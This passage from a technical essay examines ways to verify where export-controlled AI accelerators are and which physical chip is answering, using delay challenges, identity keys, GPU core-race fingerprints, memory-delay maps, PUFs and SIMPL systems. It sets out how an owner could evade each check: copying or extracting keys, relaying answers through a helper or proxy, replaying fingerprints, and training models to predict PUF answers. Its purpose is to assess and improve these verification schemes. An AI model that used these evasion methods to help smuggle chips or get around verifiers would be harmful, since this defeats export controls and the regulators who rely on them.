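Halving the work in each step then separates the hot chip from the helper. A hot chip that runs 5% slow and answers half a second late in the full test is only a quarter of a second late with half the work. A B300 helping from 50 km away is one second late in both tests, because the round trips haven't changed. A Rubin 300 km away is also one second late in the full test, but 3.5 seconds late with half the work, because it saves less time on each block.

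The pattern of wrong steps also helps distinguish a memory fault from fraud. Each step reads a twentieth of the filled memory, so a single bad 1 MB block spoils about 5% of the steps, all of which read that block. Invented steps have no block in common. The 90 checks will almost certainly find a wrong step in an honest chip with one bad block, so a verifier who treated every wrong step as fraud would wrongly accuse owners whose hardware is faulty.

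Occasional lateness is the hardest to interpret. Monfared and colleagues found that running a language model on the same GPU slowed the answers to every kind of puzzle they tried, so the verifier should first make sure that the chip is running nothing else. Ivanov and colleagues set a deadline that an honest GPU misses about once in 200 runs, so a site that tests 1,000 chips daily would have about five false alarms a day. Ivanov and colleagues restart the test after a miss. If the failures are independent, an honest chip would fail twice in a row only once in 40,000 pairs of tests. A chip that keeps failing at the same time of day may have a cooling problem, or a helper that is busy at that hour.

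Challenging many keys at once can reveal a shortage of working accelerators. Suppose a site has 100 keys but only 60 working accelerators. If the verifier challenges 50 keys, all 50 can answer on time. If it challenges 80 or 100, about 60 will, and the owner can choose which. A power limit instead slows all the chips together, and they recover gradually as the verifier challenges fewer of them.

Ordinary breakdowns explain only a few missing answers. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 export-controlled GPUs at an American supercomputing centre, where staff replaced about 0.45% a year. At that rate, a site with 1,000 chips would replace four or five a year.

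If repeated tests still point to a split, someone has to examine the hardware. Avellar and Grunewald suggest video walkthroughs with unpredictable instructions from the auditor, inspections to check that the equipment actually runs, and requests to send a randomly chosen chip to a nearby US embassy or consulate within 24 to 48 hours. A dead board could arrive on time with the correct serial number and a genuine key, so the staff there would have to install it in a machine with no other accelerator and no network connection, and run the challenge again.

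## When the key can be copied

Every keyed method so far slows a helper down by making it ask the key holder for something. This works only if the identity key can't leave its chip. If the owner copies the key to the helper, the helper can do the key operations itself without waiting, and r and m both fall to zero in the delay inequality.

In the B300 challenge, a Rubin GPU in Shenzhen with a copy of the key would need about 3.5 ms per step and finish the 2,000 steps in seven seconds. The owner could then delay the answer by five seconds, so that the verifier would receive correct results and valid signatures after a normal time. A cheap computer in Kuala Lumpur with another copy of the key could answer the pings. The other designs fail in the same way. A helper that knows the key of an encryption engine can produce the bulk data itself, and an owner who has a chip's attestation key can sign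 a report for a program that never ran. If the verifier challenged all the keys at once, the owner would still need one working accelerator per key, but those accelerators could be in any country.

### Getting a key out of a chip

A chip has to store its key in some physical form and use it in calculations. Someone with the chip, a laboratory and enough time may therefore be able to read the key, infer it from the chip's behaviour, or disturb the chip until a protection fails. An owner who wants to evade an export control is well placed to try, because they can keep the chip for years and practise on scrapped boards of the same design. But every chip has its own key, so the owner has to repeat the laboratory work for each one.

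Vendors promise only limited protection against physical attackers. For Nvidia's confidential computing, Nertney and Mandakolathur count "basic physical attacks" as in scope and "sophisticated physical attacks" as out of scope. Their example of a basic attack is an interposer, a device inserted into a connection to read the traffic. They want to stop interposers on the PCIe link and on memory from leaking data. But the host's memory relies on the CPU maker's encryption, and CPU makers don't make the same promise. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University published TEE.fail, an interposer attack on servers with current memory. AMD announced no fix in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), because physical attacks are out of scope for its protected virtual machines. Intel took the same position in *TEE.fail* (2025).

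According to SecurityWeek, the TEE.fail researchers also showed that their attack breaks the attestation of Nvidia GPUs, which relies on those virtual machines. This is a serious problem for the trusted-program test that verifiers could run today, because that test relies on the host's CPU to attest to the result.

Vendors sometimes fix flaws they consider out of scope. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes a flaw that could let someone with physical access run their own code on the security processor. AMD released updates for it in December 2025.

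An update restores trust only if the attacker does not have the root secret from which the chip derives its keys. AMD's server processors derive a separate signing key for each firmware version, so a key stolen from an old version becomes useless after an update. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports copying the root secret from EPYC Milan, one generation of these processors, using software alone. Someone who has the root secret can calculate the key for any version, so a machine can appear to be up to date when it isn't. Nvidia's H100, whose attestation key also comes partly from a fused secret, would have the same weakness if somebody copied that secret.

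Nobody seems to have published the extraction of an identity key from a Hopper or Blackwell GPU. The nearest public evidence is about a different protection on an older design. Amir (2026), in *Voltage glitch unlocks 80GB on Nvidia's CMP 170HX*, reports that someone with physical access unlocked memory on a card that Nvidia had built as an inferior A100, which shows that owners can undo some of the limits Nvidia sets at the factory. A smuggler or government laboratory that had extracted a key would have no reason to say so, so the lack of reports is weak reassurance.

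A tamper-responding enclosure would make copying harder, but current boards don't have one. The alternative is to identify the chip by its physical behaviour, so there is no key to copy.

### A race between cores

Tee and Happel fingerprint a GPU using the small manufacturing differences between GPUs of the same model. They do this by making the GPU's groups of cores race each other.

1. The verifier sends a seed.
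2. In each round, the seed picks one thread in every group of cores and gives it a short delay.
3. After the delay, each thread adds one to a counter that all the groups share. The number it finds there shows its place in the order of arrival.
4. The GPU repeats this for many rounds and regularly brings the groups back into step. The recorded places form the fingerprint.

A different seed produces a different race, so an old fingerprint is useless for a new seed. Before a chip is sold, someone has to run the races for a list of seeds and record the fingerprints. Later, the verifier sends the chip one of these seeds and looks for the recorded fingerprint whose numbers have the smallest total difference from those the chip returns.

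Tee and Happel tested 24 H200 GPUs rented through a cloud marketplace. They ran each of two seeds ten times on every GPU, for a total of 480 runs of about 2.9 seconds each. They treated eight of the ten runs as the registration record and tried to identify the GPU from the other two. They identified the right GPU 98.8% of the time from one run, and every time when they used the better match of two runs.

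With so few chips, the 95% confidence interval for two runs reaches as low as 98.5%. At that rate, a regulator testing 1,000 honest chips would misidentify 15 of them. Tee and Happel expect larger numbers of chips to need more runs, both at registration and in the test. They haven't shown that a fingerprint survives transport, power cycles, temperature changes or years of use. Security is the least certain part, because the method fails if an owner can run the race faster or simulate the chip.

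The races have one clear advantage over a key, because the compute cores themselves produce the fingerprint. A board whose cores have failed can't produce one, even if its security processor can still sign. But the race hardly uses the main memory or the matrix hardware, so a board that had lost most of its memory might still produce a good fingerprint.

### Why the race measures distance badly

Tee and Happel would also use the response time to locate the chip. They point out that the running time must be consistent, or an owner could hide the delay from moving the chip. They don't report how much it varies. If the verifier has to allow for a 1% variation in the 2.9-second running time, that is 29 ms, enough for a signal to travel about 2,900 km through fibre and back. The round trip between Kuala Lumpur and Shenzhen takes 25 ms, so a chip in Shenzhen that ran 0.9% faster than expected would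 appear to be in Kuala Lumpur.

The running time of the steadiest GPU program described so far, the checksum by Ivanov and colleagues, varied by 0.18%. If the race were equally steady, a deadline 2.5 standard deviations above the average would still leave 13 ms, enough for a signal to travel about 1,300 km and back. A shorter race would reduce this allowance but would contain fewer rounds for telling the chips apart.

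Replacing the key with the race inside a chain of computation is also difficult. At 2.9 seconds per race, a chain lasting as long as the B300 challenge would have only four steps. Each step's seed would also have to depend on the previous result, or the owner could run all the races in advance. But the verifier can judge a fingerprint only if somebody recorded the race for that seed before the sale, and nobody can do that for seeds that don't exist until the test. A short list of permitted seeds wouldn't help, because the owner could run the whole list beforehand. The race therefore works as a separate identity check, and a helper could again do the heavy computation while the registered chip ran the race.

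### A map of delays inside the chip

Another fingerprint measures how long each group of cores takes to reach different parts of memory. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, designed it for customers who rent GPUs that offer no attestation. The program has one group of cores at a time make a series of reads, each of which waits for the one before. It records the average delays in a table with a row for each group and a column for each memory location. The customer reduces the measurements to a small summary and hashes it together with the program and the network evidence. A verifier can check the summary without a GPU.

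The map is stable under load. Alpay and Alpay kept an RTX 5090, a consumer GPU, fully busy for six hours and measured its map about once a minute. The delay for a typical group varied by 0.09 clock cycles, on reads that took about 350 cycles, and every map correlated with the first at 0.9997 or higher. This was a single session on one machine, so it doesn't show whether the map survives a move to another server.

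The evidence that the map identifies an individual chip is much weaker. Alpay and Alpay compared the RTX 5090 with an RTX PRO 6000 and assigned all 358 groups of cores to the correct GPU. But these are different products, with 170 and 188 groups, so a customer could tell them apart by counting. They leave distinguishing two GPUs of the same model to earlier research. Their other measurements distinguish between designs. For example, the B200 consists of two dies, so its cores fall into two halves of 74 groups, and reads that cross between the dies take about 30 cycles longer. A map like this could expose a provider who bills for a B200 and supplies something older.

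Alpay and Alpay also suggest using the map to enforce export controls. They acknowledge that a ping check alone is vulnerable to a relay, in which a proxy in the approved country answers for a GPU elsewhere. They argue that the map prevents this because the proxy can't reproduce the enrolled GPU's map.

The argument holds for a proxy that measures its own GPU, but a proxy can more easily answer the pings itself, pass the measuring program to the enrolled GPU abroad, and return the genuine map. In the location test, 168 network probes placed a B200 within 44 km of its claimed data centre, but they timed the connection to the host computer, not the GPU. The hash that joins the map to the ping times shows that nobody changed them afterwards, but it can't show that both came from the same place. Timing the measurement wouldn't help much either, since a full map of the B200 takes about 2.5 seconds.

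The owner may not even need the enrolled GPU. The map is stable enough to serve as a fingerprint and includes no fresh challenge, so someone who has measured it once can send the same numbers again with a little noise added. The verifier could ask for randomly chosen entries, but the RTX 5090's map has only 5,440, and the owner can record them all.

### Learning a fingerprint from its answers

Seeds protect the race against simple replay, but they don't stop an owner from predicting the answers to new seeds. PUFs have the same problem, because somebody may be able to write a program that gives the same answers as the circuit even if nobody can build a second copy of it.

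Rührmair, Sehnke and colleagues (2010), in *Modeling Attacks on Physical Unclonable Functions*, demonstrated this on most electrical PUFs then in the literature. Their simplest target was the arbiter PUF, in which two signals race through a row of switches. The input sets the switches, and the output is one bit showing which signal won. Each switch adds a small delay that depends on its setting, and the total decides the winner. A circuit with 128 switches therefore has only 129 unknown numbers, and a machine-learning program can estimate them from recorded inputs and outputs.

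Designers had made the circuit harder to learn by combining the answers of several arbiters with XOR. The "lightweight" design also scrambled the arbiters' inputs. The "feed-forward" design instead let early parts of the race set later switches. The table shows the results and single-core training times for circuits with 128 switches.

| Design | Recorded answers | Correct predictions | Training time |
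|---|---|---|---|
| One arbiter | 39,200 | 99.9% | 2.1 seconds |
| Five arbiters with XOR | 500,000 | 99% | 16.6 hours |
| Lightweight, five arbiters | 1,000,000 | 99% | 267 days |
| Feed-forward, eight loops | 50,000 | 99% | 3.3 hours per attempt |

Many cores could shorten the 267 days by trying different guesses at once, because the program spends much of that time starting again from new random guesses.

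These circuits are also noisy, so a model needn't be perfect to pass for the original. A single arbiter with 64 switches repeats about 95% of its answers when the temperature and voltage change, and Rührmair and colleagues reached that accuracy with 640 recorded answers. They generated their data from a mathematical model of the circuits. Their attacks on the XOR and feed-forward designs still worked when the researchers deliberately corrupted some of the answers. Rührmair, Sölter and colleagues later extended the work to data from real chips in *PUF Modeling Attacks on Simulated and Silicon Data*.

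A long chain is more demanding, because one wrong answer spoils everything after it. The PUF checksum loop by Schulz and colleagues has 40,000 steps, so a model that is right 99.9% of the time would almost certainly fail. According to Rührmair and colleagues, the number of answers needed to learn an arbiter with k switches is roughly

0.5 × (k + 1) / ε,

where ε is the share of wrong predictions. With one answer per step, an error rate of one in 40,000 gives the model about a 37% chance of completing the chain. For 128 switches, this takes about 2.6 million answers. The loop reads about 14,000 answers a second, so an owner who could see them would collect enough in about three minutes, if the formula holds at such low error rates.

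Rührmair and colleagues could not break some designs in 2010, such as eight arbiters with 512 switches each, combined with XOR. Adding more arbiters makes the circuit exponentially harder to learn but also makes its answers exponentially less reliable. Adding more switches avoids this drawback, but the difficulty rises more slowly. A designer can also hash the answers inside the chip so that the owner never sees the originals. This blocks the attack unless the owner can tap the signals between the PUF and the hashing circuit, which would again require physical access to the chip's interior.

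Nobody seems to have tried to model the GPU race. An owner with the chip could collect about 30,000 runs a day, each with thousands of clues about how quickly the groups reach the counter. The maps by Alpay and Alpay suggest that these delays hardly change from hour to hour, which would make the race easier to predict. But the groups also interfere with each other, which may be much harder to model than the switches of an arbiter. Tee and Happel expect the method to need several rounds of attack and redesign before anyone could rely on it.

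### Circuits that anyone can simulate slowly

If secrets leak and fingerprints can be learned, a designer might publish the fingerprint's model from the start and rely on speed. In *SIMPL Systems* (short for "SIMulation Possible, but Laborious"), Rührmair (2009) proposed a physical system with a public description that lets anyone calculate its answers, but only slowly. The system's owner can get answers faster than anyone simulating it, and nobody should be able to build a copy.

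To identify a device, the verifier sends random challenges and times the answers. It rejects them if they take more than twice as long as the real system could need. Otherwise it checks some or all of them by simulation, with no time limit. If the real system is only slightly faster than a simulation, network delays might hide the difference, so Rührmair suggests feeding each answer into the next challenge until the difference is large enough to measure. As with the signing loop, anyone can check the chain, because the system's description is public.

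A SIMPL system could serve as the key operation in an accelerator test. A distant helper would then have two choices at each step. It could ask the real system and lose a round trip, or simulate it and lose time that way. Suppose the real system takes s and the fastest simulation takes G times as long. The test catches a simulating helper if

(G − 1)s > t(1 − 1/a) + D/N.

In the B300 challenge, t is 5 ms, s is 1 ms and D/N is 0.085 ms. A simulation that takes only twice as long as the real system adds 1 ms per step for the helper, but a Rubin GPU saves 2.5 ms on the block, so the helper passes. G would have to be above 3.6 to catch this helper, and above 6.1 to catch an infinitely fast one.

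The gap also has to last for the life of the chip. If simulations sped up as much as training did with Rubin, a twofold lead would disappear in one generation.

Some physical systems might have a much larger lead. Rührmair describes a block of transparent material containing about 100,000 tiny spheres that scatter laser light. The light pattern forms in picoseconds, while simulating it takes about 10¹² steps. If each step is one arithmetic operation, a Rubin GPU at its peak of 4 petaflops would need 0.25 ms. A chain of 21 patterns in every step of the test would then take the helper longer to simulate than the 5 ms that an infinitely fast block could save it. If the owner spread each simulation over several GPUs, the verifier would need more patterns.

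The definition of a SIMPL system assumes that an attacker has access to it for only a limited time. That suits a payment card that someone borrows briefly, but a chip's owner has the chip permanently and can measure it as carefully as laboratory equipment allows. The system would also have to be inseparable from the accelerator's arithmetic units, or the owner could move it to the helper. Rührmair left the construction to later work, and *Towards Electrical, Integrated Implementations of SIMPL Systems* (Rührmair, Chen and colleagues, 2009) discussed versions that would fit on an ordinary chip. No current accelerator is known to contain a SIMPL system.

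### Noticing a copy and recovering from it

A copied key gives perfect answers, so no test of the key can reveal the copy. The verifier would need other evidence. For example, customs officers might seize a chip abroad whose key is still being used to answer pings from Kuala Lumpur. A learned fingerprint, by contrast, is likely to contain mistakes. The verifier could also send the same seed twice, because a real GPU's two answers differ slightly, while a crude model gives the same answer both times. A careful owner would add realistic noise to defeat this check.

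| Method | How the owner defeats it | What the verifier might notice | How the verifier could recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity key | Copies the secret | Nothing in the answers | Issue a new key by firmware if the root secret is safe, or revoke the certificate |
| Map of delays | Records it once and replays it | Repeated maps that are too similar | Find a different measurement |
| Seeded race | Learns to predict it | Unusual errors or too little noise | Switch to a race that the owner has not seen |
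| SIMPL system | Builds a faster simulation | Faster simulations, which the verifier can measure for itself | Use longer chains, as long as the real system keeps its lead |

Revoking a certificate is a reasonable response when one owner has copied one key, because only that chip stops being trusted. It does much more harm when the weakness is in the chip's design, because revoking every chip of that type would also penalize honest owners.

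Tee and Happel suggest preparing many different races, so that an owner who has learned the known ones can't be sure of passing the next test. But for each new race, the verifier needs a record of every chip's results from before the sale to compare with later ones. If the owner made the record later, unsupervised, it could come from another GPU. Making the records is also slow. With eight runs per seed, recording enough seeds for one test a day over five years would occupy each chip for nearly 12 hours.

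A verifier could require both a signing loop and a race. An owner who had copied a dead board's key to a working GPU would pass the signing loop but fail the race, unless the owner had also learned the board's fingerprint while it still worked. The combination is less effective against an owner who moves a working chip to Shenzhen and leaves a copy of its key in Kuala Lumpur. The chip can run both tests itself, and the detour through Kuala Lumpur adds 25 ms to each, well within the B300 challenge's 170 ms tolerance.
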